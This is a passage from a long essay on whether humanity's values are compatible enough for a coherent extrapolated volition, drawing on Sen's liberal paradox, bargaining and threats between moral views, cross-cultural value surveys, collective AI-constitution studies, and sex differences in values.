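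Julian Blau later proved that the paradox arises only when people have "nosy" preferences, meaning preferences about choices that are someone else's to make. Many of the preferences that men and women have about each other are nosy, though extrapolation might weaken some of them. Prude might stop minding if he learned that the novel did its readers no harm, and Alice might not want to be someone who cares about the colour of Bob's house. Sen thought individual freedom would ultimately depend on people coming to respect each other's personal choices, because no rule for collective decisions could guarantee it.

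But a person who opposes slavery also has a preference about how other people live, and few would want extrapolation to remove it. A slave owner may call that preference nosy, but an abolitionist would answer that owning someone is not a private matter. So anyone who wants to set nosy preferences aside must first decide who is entitled to make which choices, and people disagree about that too.

Pedro Schwartz, a former student of Sen's, offered a less demanding solution in an essay for Econlib. Suppose Lewd owns the only surviving copy of the book. He can sell it to Prude for a high price before reading it, and Prude can lock it away. Both men are better off, and neither has forced the other to do anything. Schwartz argued that societies develop property and markets partly because these institutions stop such conflicts from spreading, and he complained that Sen's book never mentions private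 property.

The sale works because there is only one copy. In a world of abundance, Lewd could take Prude's money and print another. Prude would have to pay him never to read the book, and make the same offer to everyone else who might enjoy it. People with no interest in the book could claim they were about to read it, just to collect the payment. An AI might enforce the contracts, but Prude could still run out of money long before he had paid everyone.

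The strength of the preferences matters as well. Lewd might greatly enjoy the novel, while Prude would be only mildly annoyed if Lewd read it. Sen's theorem leaves this difference out because it uses only the order in which people rank the outcomes. A society in which everybody cares a lot about their own life and slightly about their neighbours' lives could give people their freedom and leave nearly all of them close to satisfied.

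### How fast returns diminish

Conflicts over resources depend on how much people gain from having more. Ann and Ben both care about pleasure and knowledge, but their values now differ a little more than before. Ann gives pleasure a weight of 0.6 and knowledge 0.4, while Ben does the reverse. They have one unit of resources to divide between the two goods.

Suppose first that value is linear, so that twice as much of a good is worth twice as much. If *x* is the share that goes to pleasure and *y* the share that goes to knowledge, Ann's score is 0.6*x* + 0.4*y*. She would put everything into pleasure and score 0.6. Ben would put everything into knowledge, which gives Ann 0.4, or about 67% of her best. If they put half into each good, she scores 0.5, or about 83% of her best. Ben's weights mirror hers, so he also gets about 67% of his best under her choice and 83% under the even split.

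Now suppose returns diminish, so four times as much of a good is worth only twice as much. Ann's score becomes 0.6√*x* + 0.4√*y*. She no longer wants to put everything into pleasure, because the first bit of knowledge is worth more to her than the last bit of pleasure. Her best division is about 0.69 pleasure and 0.31 knowledge, which scores 0.721. Ben's favourite division is the reverse, which scores 0.666 for Ann, or 92% of her best. An even split scores 0.707, or 98%.

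The table adds a second pair, whose weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The percentages show how close each person comes to their own best outcome.

| Weights | Value of resources | Under the other person's ideal | Under an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Linear | 67% | 83% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Square root | 92% | 98% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Linear | 11% | 56% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Square root | 22% | 78% |

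Two people with very different values get 78% from an even split when their returns diminish, almost as much as the 83% that people with similar values get when returns are linear. Compatibility therefore depends on how fast people's returns diminish as well as on how similar their values are, and studies that measure only similarity leave out the first factor.

Diminishing returns also make it worth compromising over a single pool of resources. If value is linear in resources, Ann and Ben could toss a coin and let the winner decide everything. Each would get 83% on average, the same as from an even split. If value grows with the square root of resources, each would get 96% on average from the coin toss and 98% from the split. If returns were increasing, so that twice as much of a good was worth four times as much, each would get only 42% from an even split, and both would prefer the coin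 toss.

These figures apply only if neither person objects to what the other wants. If Ann thought knowledge was harmful, Ben's ideal world would be worse for her than an empty one, even with diminishing returns.

Most ordinary wants have diminishing returns. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first. But a reader commenting on the Arbital article pointed out that a growing supply of resources settles conflict only between people who want happy, normal lives. Many people also have preferences about the world as a whole, and satisfying these always takes resources that somebody else could use. A utilitarian who wants as many happy beings as possible will always have a use for another galaxy. So will a selfish person who wants to collect galaxies, or who thinks 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good as 1,000.

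Abundance may therefore leave the hardest conflicts until last, because people who have satisfied their limited wants will still have unlimited ones.

### Trade between people with different values

In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse start from the premise that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. One way to reach such a future would be for most people with power to converge on the right values and be motivated to act on them. They think this is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truths may be so strange that people learn them and don't care, or avoid learning them. If there aren't, little would lead people to exactly the same view. For example, two classical utilitarians could disagree about which kind of bliss is best and what kind of brain or computer should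 experience it.

Forethought gives another reason why people's present agreement might not last. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, partly because they are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can directly provide what people ultimately want, one person may want pure bliss and another may want lives full of satisfied ambitions, and good health will no longer be enough to satisfy both.

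This is a much higher standard of agreement than Yudkowsky's. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of bliss might still agree that nobody should be tortured. Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about convergence, humanity could still have a coherent extrapolated volition that covers the basics.

They are more hopeful about trade. A collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can end up with most of them while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most other owners would rather have the money. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

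In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a bargain in which environmentalists keep the Earth while utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies. This can work even if both groups' values are linear in resources, because each group gives up something it values less than what it gets. Groups can also trade if they differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they will accept. Superintelligent advisers could find such bargains easily and write contracts that nobody could break, which would remove two of today's obstacles to trade.

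The same resources can sometimes satisfy people with different values. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom. If they split the world evenly and value is linear in resources, each gets 50% of what it could have had. But if they can create beings who are 90% as blissful as the most blissful possible beings and 90% as wise as the wisest, each group gets 90%.

Similar values can make this harder. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob, but she can probably make a better bargain with Claudia, because a temple can be built in a forest but an act of worship can't honour both gods.

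It matters, then, how many people would have wants that never run out, and whether those wants would be generous. Billionaires don't seem to direct most of their money to helping others. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This seems to count against the hopeful argument that very rich people get so little from spending more on themselves that even a weak wish to help others should eventually direct most of their money. Perhaps some billionaires are still competing with each other for rank, a want that wealth doesn't exhaust.

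The commenter OscarD suggested that as people become richer and happier, they have more time to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that ethics still has to compete with everything else rich people can do with their leisure.

### Threats and concentrated power

People can put pressure on someone by threatening what that person cares about. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he does, he has less to use for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either outcome is worse by Bob's standards than if Alice didn't exist.

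Even rare threats could do enormous damage if it is easier to make things bad than to make them good. For example, if a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats would cancel all the good that the other 99% does. Forethought adds that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. It isn't clear that all groups would accept a legal system that prevented threats, since some would expect to gain from making them.

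MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if people could prevent such threats, trade would give most kinds of moral view a future close to the best possible, with linear views as the main exception. Views that are easy to satisfy would need only a small share of the universe. Preventing threats is therefore valuable to people who disagree about almost everything else, though MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that they have not studied the subject closely.

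Trade also requires that people with different values have something to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that concentrated power is dangerous because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. They were surprised by how many people thought that even a single ruler would have a good chance of bringing about a nearly ideal future, a stronger version of Habryka's optimism about Putin.

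OscarD objected that this is only half of the effect. A small group drawn at random is also more likely to contain an unusually large share of such people. Suppose one person in 100 has the right values. An assembly of 10,000 random people would almost certainly include about 100 such people. A ruling council of ten would have a 90% chance of including none, but if it did include one, that person would have a tenth of the power. On average, people with the right values would make up 1% of either group.

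OscarD still thought concentrating power was bad, for a reason MacAskill said he had intended all along. If trade lets a small minority get most of what it wants, going from no power to 1% helps it far more than going from 1% to 10%. So the few times a random council gives the minority extra power don't make up for the many times it gives them none. Real councils also aren't random, because people who seek power probably have worse values than average.

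Spreading power widely does not guarantee trade either, since a majority can ban things that only a minority values. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as bans on some of the best experiences money can buy. Such a ban enforces a nosy preference by law, and it stops the minority from getting what it wants even if resources are plentiful.

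OscarD was more hopeful, suggesting that people who sincerely look for the right values could gradually persuade others over many generations. Moorhouse answered that this works only if better moral views are also more persuasive, and that some bad ideas may spread more easily. That worry is reasonable given what deliberation experiments and AI persuaders have shown.

MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will have on average 5–10% of the value of the best future people could achieve. This is an average over many possible futures, not a 5–10% chance that things go well. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put the figure below 1%, and he raised it partly because of the prospect of trade.

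In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 question-and-answer session with Moorhouse, a reader asked why anyone should aim at the best future if this analysis suggests they will probably miss it. The reader compared society to a ship on a sea with better and worse regions, and would rather improve the ship so that it reliably drifts towards the better ones. This seems a sensible priority for people with different values, because they can agree that a region is better than the present one without agreeing on a destination.

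Moorhouse warned in the same discussion that a low percentage doesn't imply a bleak world. A future with only a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value could still be far better than the present, with more joy and freedom than anyone has known. People with limited wants might have everything they wanted in it, while a utilitarian who could always use another galaxy would think humanity had wasted nearly all of its opportunity.

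## How much do values differ between groups, and how much within them?

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined environmentalists striking a bargain with utilitarians. The members of each group share a goal by definition, so one negotiator could represent each group. Nobody could bargain on behalf of all men, or all Pakistanis, unless the members of that group mostly wanted the same things. Surveys can measure how much a group's members agree, but only in their present values.

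### Dividing the variation in two

Suppose six people rate the importance of independence from 0 to 10. The three people in group A answer 3, 5 and 7, and the three in group B answer 5, 7 and 9. The groups' averages are 5 and 7, and the average of all six answers is 6.

Variance measures how much people differ, and is the average squared distance from the mean. It is 3.67 for all six people together and 2.67 within each group. The remaining 1 comes from the gap between the groups, because each group's average is one point away from the overall mean of 6. So 27% of the variance lies between the groups and 73% within them, which means that knowing someone's group would help a little in guessing their answer.

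Psychologists more often report the effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so *d* is about 1.2 here. If the two groups are the same size and their answers follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width, *d* determines three other figures. The area the two curves share, called the overlap, is 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the other is Φ(*d*/√2). The share of the variance between the groups is *d*²/(*d*² + 4).

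| *d* | Overlap | Chance that the member of the higher group scores higher | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 94% | 54% | 0.6% |
| 0.32 | 87% | 59% | 2.5% |
| 0.80 | 69% | 71% | 14% |
| 2.00 | 32% | 92% | 50% |

Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large, but even then 86% of the variance is within the groups. Similarly, if 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, only 4% of the variance in support is between the groups.

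Even a small difference between averages can be conspicuous at the extremes. When *d* is 0.32, people who score at least three standard deviations above the lower group's average are about 2.7 times as common in the higher group. Most of the fiercest campaigners on a question may come from one group. This can make that group look united to outsiders, even though most of its members hold opinions that are just as common in the other group.

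The variance doesn't show what kind of disagreement a group contains. Its members might be spread smoothly across the scale or split into two opposing camps. They might also have answered carelessly.

### Many small differences

Small differences between groups can add up across traits. If two groups differ by 0.15 standard deviations on each of ten independent traits, the combined difference is 0.15 × √10, or about 0.47, and the overlap falls from 94% to 81%. Someone who knew a person's scores on all ten could guess their group correctly 59% of the time, compared with 53% from a single trait. With a thousand such traits, the combined difference would be 4.7, the overlap would be about 2%, and guesses would be right 99% of the time.

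The members of each group would agree with one another no more than before. If the scores are in standard deviations, the squared difference between two members of the same group averages 2 per trait, or 20 over ten traits. For two people from different groups, the ten-trait total averages 20.2. Over a thousand traits, the totals are 2,000 and 2,022.5. A machine could then identify each person's group almost without error, although by this measure people would be only about 1% further from outsiders than from members of their own group.

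Geneticists have had a similar argument. Richard Lewontin calculated in 1972 that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within populations. A. W. F. Edwards pointed out in 2003 that a computer could still assign people to populations by combining information from many genes. Both were right, because Lewontin was measuring how variation is distributed and Edwards was considering whether it can be used to classify people.

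The combined difference matters only for decisions that depend on all ten traits at once. Someone choosing between two whole societies might weigh them all, and the two groups' preferences could then differ by 0.47, which is still small compared with the disagreement within each group. Correlated traits also usually produce a smaller combined difference than independent ones.

### Six ways of dividing people

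Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, calculated how much groups overlap in their answers to the World Values Survey, using data from 86,272 people in 60 countries. They divided people by sex, age, education, income, religion and country, and compared the groups on 22 measures. These included ten basic values, trust in strangers, political position, and attitudes to sexual behaviour, dishonesty and domestic violence.

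The average overlap was 97% between the sexes and 96% between groups defined by age, income or education. It was about 90% between religions and 84% between countries. Hanel and colleagues counted two groups as more different than alike if they overlapped by less than half and their medians were more than half the scale apart. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons met both conditions, all of them between countries.

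Country therefore matters more than sex or income, but most of the variation is still within countries. The average effect size between two countries was 0.39. If country averages follow a normal distribution, the average difference between two countries is about 1.13 times the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation is then about 0.35 and the variance about 0.12, compared with a variance of 1 within countries, so roughly 11% of the total variance lies between countries.

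The Global Preference Survey gives a similar figure using different questions. Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness in about 80,000 people across 76 countries. On average, about a tenth of the variation lay between countries. These preferences matter for a collective choice because a patient person and an impatient one may want an AI to use the same resources at times centuries apart.

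Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared values across countries using three datasets, each with a different measure of values. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, another covered representative samples in 19 European countries, and the third was the World Values Survey. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, which they took to refute strong claims that culture determines people's values. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity appeared to be a value on which people agreed within countries but differed between them.

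Random error in people's answers makes groups look more similar than they are. The World Values Survey used a single question for each of the ten basic values, and people answer single questions partly at random. If half the variance within each country were noise, the true effect size between countries would average 0.55 instead of 0.39, the overlap would be 78%, and the share of variance between countries would be 19%. Extrapolation would presumably remove careless answers, so groups might differ more clearly than they do in surveys. But it could also make members of the same group differ from each other in new ways.

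Low overlap can also exaggerate a difference. Answers on trust in science from India and Libya overlap by only 42%. The median score was 6.3 out of 10 in India and 9.7 in Libya, so most people in both countries trust science, though Libyans trust it more. A policy of listening to scientists might please people in both countries.

### A shared ranking

People can also rank their values in the same order but differ in how strongly they hold each one. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked people to rate dozens of values as guiding principles in their lives, then grouped the answers into ten types of value. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, plus samples of teachers from 56 nations and students from 54.

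In the 13 national samples, benevolence (honesty, loyalty and helpfulness towards people one is close to) ranked first. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (justice and concern for all people) tied for second, followed by security and conformity. Achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition ranked lower, and power came last. The correlation between each nation's ratings and the average of the others ranged from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans (1 would mean an identical pattern). The teachers and students produced nearly the same order.

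The ranking seems to form early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, a study of 3,088 children aged 7 to 11, found it in the United States, New Zealand and four European countries. This is weak evidence about children elsewhere.

These correlations compare averages, which hide personal differences. Suppose 30% of the variation in each person's ratings came from a ranking shared by all humans and 70% was peculiar to that person. Two strangers' ratings would correlate at only 0.3, but the averages of 200 people from each of two countries would correlate at 0.99, because the personal differences would cancel out. Schwartz and Bardi's figures therefore show that nations are alike on average, but individuals may still disagree a lot. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke similarly argue that averages are a poor way to capture how compatible people's values are within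 a culture, and they propose looking at the whole distribution instead.

The same ranking can also produce conflict, because benevolence ranks first nearly everywhere but is directed at one's own family and friends. The high rank of universalism, which also concerns outsiders, is better evidence that people's wishes for the world would be compatible.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the ranking reflects what groups need to survive. In their account, families and societies teach people to cooperate first and to work hard second, and tolerate some self-indulgence so that people don't become frustrated and withdraw. If so, people might agree less once an AI had met those needs, much as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested about health and wealth.

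The main exception was Africa. Black African teachers and students rated conformity as most important and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. The African students' ratings correlated at 0.73 with the worldwide pattern but at 0.94 with ratings from other African nations. Of everything in the data, this looks most like a regional set of values. But the data covered only five or six African nations, and some respondents there may have found such an abstract questionnaire hard to use. In six samples, including those from Nigeria, Uganda and Namibia, the answers didn't clearly separate some of the values. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first, so the pattern isn't unique to Africa.

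### Where countries differ greatly

An average over 22 measures can hide a few very large differences. The smallest overlap Hanel and colleagues found was 6%, between Pakistan and the Netherlands, on whether abortion, homosexuality and similar personal matters are ever justifiable. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), the median was 1.1 in Pakistan and 7.1 in the Netherlands. On domestic violence, answers from Rwanda and Sweden overlapped by 28%. The median answer was the lowest possible in Sweden and 4.7 in Rwanda, still on the disapproving side of the scale.

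Countries differ just as sharply on religion. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2018, more than 90% of adults in Pakistan called religion very important in their lives, compared with about 10% in Japan. If the figures were exactly 90% and 10%, about 64% of the variance in answers would lie between the two countries. Views on the roles of men and women in the family and at work show similar gaps. In the World Values Survey, most Egyptians agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, but almost no Swedes do.

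Here, unlike in most of the data, members of a group agree with one another and differ from outsiders. Many of these differences concern how other people should live, so they could affect what a collective volition would allow. A Pakistani who thinks homosexuality is never justifiable may want it forbidden everywhere, which is the kind of preference about somebody else's life that Sen described.

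These differences between countries may not survive extrapolation. Many of them rest partly on beliefs about God, and either a Pakistani believer or a Dutch atheist might have to give those beliefs up on learning the truth. Opinion on sexual morality has also moved a long way in Western countries within a few decades, without any change in people's genes or basic emotions. And people may hide their disagreement from an interviewer if an unpopular answer could get them into trouble, which makes a country look more united than it is.

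The difference over obedience may be harder to resolve, because it doesn't rest so obviously on a disputed fact. Parents can know everything about how obedient and independent children turn out and still disagree about which they would rather raise. Fischer and Schwartz singled out conformity, and Jackson and Medvedev found countries moving apart on whether children should learn obedience.

### Sorting people without labels

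All these comparisons start by dividing people, by sex or nationality for example, and then measure the gap between the groups. Researchers can also start with people's answers and use a computer to group those who answered similarly. If humanity contained a few natural blocs, this method might reveal them even if no census recorded them.

Sorting people by their opinions always produces groups, whether or not real blocs exist. Suppose opinions on a question follow a single bell curve. A program that sorts people into two groups will cut the curve in the middle. The averages of the two halves will be 1.6 standard deviations apart, and 64% of the variance will lie between them, the same share as in the example of religion in Pakistan and Japan. Yet people just on either side of the cut will have almost the same opinion. A gap between the groups would be better evidence of real blocs, and so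 would groups sorted on one set of questions that also agree among themselves on another set.

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that it had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers averaged the answers for each of 130 countries and grouped the countries into three clusters: Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan), and Southern (Latin America, France and some places under French influence). The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for saving humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one.

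These clusters roughly match culture and geography, but almost no other result was possible because the researchers sorted countries rather than people. They could not have found a cluster of women, or of conservatives, spread across the world. Individuals' answers differed little by sex, age, education, income, politics or religion. The visitors had chosen to take part and were mostly young, educated men, so they don't represent their countries well.

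*Self-Construals and Values in Different Cultural and Socioeconomic Contexts* (Imamoğlu and Karakitapoğlu-Aygün, 2004) divided 422 Turkish and 441 American students into four types according to how distinct from other people and how connected to them they felt. Students of the same type held similar values in both countries. This shows that a Turk and an American can have more similar values than two Turks. It doesn't show that humanity naturally divides into four types, because the types came from a psychological theory and all the participants were students.

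Political parties look more like blocs than men and women do. In 2017 the Pew Research Center reported an average gap of 36 percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on ten political values, compared with 7 points between men and women. But even with a 36-point gap, members of the same party often disagree. If 68% of one party and 32% of the other agree with a statement, two randomly chosen members of the same party will disagree about it 44% of the time. People also choose a party partly because of their opinions, so some of the gap exists by definition, as it does between individualists and collectivists.

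### What people want from an AI

Surveys about how AI systems should behave are a little closer to the choice CEV is about. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model, then trained a model on the result (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Polis, the software that collected the votes, sorted participants into two opinion groups, but most statements had broad support in both.

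Polis groups people only by their votes, so it could have found a division that cut across party, sex and age. But it always produces at least two groups, so finding two is not evidence that Americans form two camps about AI. The broad support is more informative, because it held in both groups even though Polis had split people where their votes differed most.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Anthropic's selection was somewhat stricter, because it scored each statement by multiplying its support in one group by its support in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other would score 0.36, while one with 65% in both would score 0.42. People in the minority in both groups would still have had little influence.

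Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for variation in a much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests to a chatbot and prepared answers that expressed different values. For example, a chatbot might comfort a grieving person by appealing to their faith or by advising them that healing takes time. Most of the answers varied along one of two dimensions. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the second from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. Each participant saw 20 of the requests and, for each one, chose among answers at either extreme, a balanced answer and a language model's default answer.

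In all five countries, people's average choices formed a single hump near the balanced position. One would expect a single hump if people varied by degrees, whereas two hostile blocs would more likely have produced two. Every country also had large numbers of traditional and secular people, and of people who leaned towards security and towards self-expression, so no country's people shared a single set of values on these two dimensions.

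Some of the apparent variety may be chance, because each person answered only a few questions on each dimension. Someone who answered seven questions by picking at random between the two extremes (scored 0 and 1) and the balanced answer (scored 0.5) would have a 25% chance of averaging at least 0.2 away from the middle. The single hump also describes only two dimensions, and a bloc that cared about animals or the welfare of AI systems might not show up on either.

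Zhang and colleagues found much less variety in language models than in people. They gave the same requests to 21 models. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they covered only 41% of people's preferences. Newer models may differ, but this lack of variety can mislead anyone who measures agreement by asking people to choose between a model's answers. If none of the answers is religious, a believer and an atheist may pick the same one and appear to agree.

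*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read 5 to 20 difficult requests and ranked four answers to each one. OpenAI had generated the answers, which were meant to reflect different opinions. It then compared people's rankings with those of a model told to apply OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company wants its systems to behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They agreed most about honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty, and least about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

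That 80% measures participants' agreement with a machine's reading of a company document. How much they agreed with each other depends on how their disagreements with the machine were distributed. Suppose each case offered two answers. If a random 20% of participants rejected the machine's choice in each case, two participants would agree 68% of the time. If participants unanimously accepted its choice in four cases out of five and unanimously rejected it in the fifth, they would always agree with each other. Since the disagreements clustered on certain subjects, the actual rate of agreement was probably somewhere in between.

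The participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, so the survey may have missed some of the sharpest differences between countries. OpenAI acknowledged that the participants' disagreements reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, but it focused on shared preferences and left those divides to later work. It has published the answers, so other researchers could check whether the same people reject its approach to both political and sexual content. If so, those people may belong to a bloc with a wider shared outlook, but if they are mostly different people, the disagreements are specific to each issue, and people who disagree on one question would often agree on another.

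## Do men and women form two coherent volitions?

If men and women had opposed volitions, each held by half of humanity, an AI following CEV could do very little wherever they clashed. Yudkowsky's essay *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) describes a future in which men and women separate completely, but it is about romance, not their values in general.

### Opposite sides of the galaxy

The essay starts from a joke that most of humanity would be better off living in a volcano lair with "catgirls", by which Yudkowsky means artificial romantic partners without consciousness. He worried that people might really choose them. Men and women are attracted to each other because they need each other to reproduce, but evolution did not shape either sex to make the other happy. Most men are not what most women would most prefer, and vice versa. He could easily imagine men settling the east side of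 the galaxy with their ideal artificial women while women settled the west side with their ideal artificial men.

This struck Yudkowsky as sad. He thought love between two conscious people might be the most complicated thing humans do, and that a partner made to please would replace it with something much simpler. A reader answered that an artificial partner needn't be easy, since a chess computer can give a champion a better game than any person could. Yudkowsky would rather have changed both sexes slightly. He was willing to bet that a few small changes to behaviour or desires could solve 90% of the needless relationship frustration for much of the population, and that people would still love someone who wasn't tailored to them. But he couldn't show why people who didn't share his wish for humankind to stay together should be bound by it.

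The frustration Yudkowsky had in mind comes partly from arithmetic. Suppose three men want sex three, four and five times a week, and three women want it two, three and four times. Two of the men could find a perfect match, but that would leave a man who wants five with a woman who wants two. The men's wishes add up to three more than the women's, so however the six pair up, the differences within couples total at least three. Yudkowsky made this point when he wrote that each person probably has a soulmate somewhere, if one ignores the competition.

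He also guessed that gay and lesbian couples are happier than heterosexual ones, and he thought a quick web search confirmed it. But Gunnar Andersson and colleagues later reported, in 2006, that same-sex partnerships in Norway and Sweden broke up more often than marriages between men and women, and that partnerships between women were the least stable. Couples break up for many reasons, and fewer of the same-sex couples had children to keep them together. Still, if the mismatch between the sexes were the main problem in relationships, we would expect same-sex couples to last longer.

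Even a severe mismatch of this kind would not mean that men and women have two separate systems of values. A husband and wife who are sexually dissatisfied with each other may agree completely about animals, punishment and how to treat the poor.

### Conflicts of reproductive interest

The evolutionary argument behind the essay starts from parental investment. In 1972 Robert Trivers argued that the sex that invests more in each child will be choosier about partners, and that members of the other sex will compete with one another for mates. A woman must carry a baby for nine months and usually invests far more in raising it, while a man might invest only a few minutes. Many fathers do invest a great deal, but they can't be as sure as mothers that a child is theirs. Selection may therefore have favoured men who guarded their partners jealously, and also women who relied on one man's help while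 secretly having a child by another man with better genes.

Experiments on fruit flies show that such conflicts can do damage. In 1996 William Rice bred flies for many generations so that the males could adapt to the females but the females could not adapt in return. The males got better at leaving offspring, and the females that mated with them died sooner. When Brett Holland and Rice later made flies breed in lifelong pairs, the males became less harmful to their mates, because a male with only one mate loses offspring whenever he hurts her. So the conflict depends on each partner's chance of having young with somebody else. Likewise, in humans, two people who have children only with each other have the same number of descendants.

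Humans are probably closer to the second experiment than to the first. Genetic studies of family trees in western Europe suggest that only about 1% of children had a biological father other than the one on record, though this doesn't rule out a history of stronger conflict.

Shared genes also limit how far the sexes can diverge. Except for the few on the Y chromosome, a man's genes have spent much of their history in women's bodies. An ordinary gene that gave men 2% more surviving children and women 3% fewer would tend to die out, because the loss in women would outweigh the gain in men. This limit doesn't apply to genes that are active in only one sex, which is one way sex differences can evolve. But about half of a typical man's grandchildren come through his daughters, so he has a reproductive interest in how other men treat them.

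Natural selection does not give all men a shared interest. Every child has one father and one mother, so a man who has more children than average mostly does so by leaving other men with fewer. The conflicts Trivers described are between individual partners and between rivals of the same sex, so they give no reason to expect men to act as a group.

Finally, selection pressures aren't people's goals. Jealousy may have evolved because it helped men avoid raising other men's children, but a husband who discovers an affair doesn't stop being jealous when a DNA test shows that the children are his. He wants his wife to be faithful. A couple who adopt a child instead of having one aren't mistaken about what they want. An extrapolation would start from such emotions and loyalties and count reproductive success only as far as people care about it.

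### How far their values differ

Surveys of values give little support to the idea that men and women form two camps. In *Sex differences in value priorities*, Schwartz and Rubel (2005) compared the sexes on the ten types of value that Schwartz and Bardi had ranked, using data from 77,528 people in 127 samples from 70 countries. Men gave more importance to power, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and self-direction, while women gave more to benevolence, universalism and, less consistently, security. The sexes didn't differ on tradition or conformity.

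The median difference between men and women was only 0.15 standard deviations, which means their distributions overlapped by about 94%. The largest difference, for power, was 0.32. Sex typically explained less of the variation than age did, and much less than culture.

Words such as "loyalty" or "success" might mean different things to men and women, which could hide a difference in their values. Struch, Schwartz and Van Der Kloot (2002), in *Meanings of basic values for women and men*, tested this with 11,244 people in eight cultural regions and found no consistent difference in meaning. *Value priorities and gender*, a study of a national sample of Israelis, did not find even the small differences in importance seen elsewhere. Men and women gave the same importance to all ten types of value, although age, education and ethnicity affected people's answers.

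The Global Preference Survey gives similar results for choices about money, risk and other people. Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, used its data to compare the sexes. Women were more altruistic than men by 0.11 standard deviations, slightly more trusting and slightly more willing to return favours. Men were more willing to take risks (by 0.17) and to punish unfairness (by 0.13), and were slightly more patient. If these six preferences were independent, the combined difference would be about 0.26, and the sexes would still overlap by 90%.

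Men and women differ a little more in their moral judgements. *Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020) analysed answers from 336,691 people to a questionnaire about which considerations matter when deciding what is right. Women scored higher on care, fairness and purity, while differences on loyalty and authority were negligible and varied between cultures. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) lists the difference on care in this sample as 0.45, but these people had visited a research website, and most were American. The difference on care was only 0.27 in a second international sample of 11,969 people, which the 2020 paper used as a check.

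Zakharin and Bates also tested about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States with a newer version of the questionnaire. Women scored higher on care by about a third of a standard deviation. Among the Americans, women averaged roughly 4.2 out of 5 and men 3.9, so both sexes described themselves as caring a lot. Women also favoured equal outcomes more, and men gave slightly more weight to loyalty, authority and rewards that match effort. The difference on purity disappeared. Zakharin and Bates suggest that women had scored higher on purity in the older questionnaire because it included questions about disgusting acts, and women feel disgust more strongly.

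On loyalty, authority, purity and rewards for effort taken together, the expected gap between an 18-year-old and an 80-year-old was 0.78 standard deviations, several times the gap between men and women. People do not usually think of the young and the old as having separate volitions, partly because the young expect to become old.

### What they want in a partner

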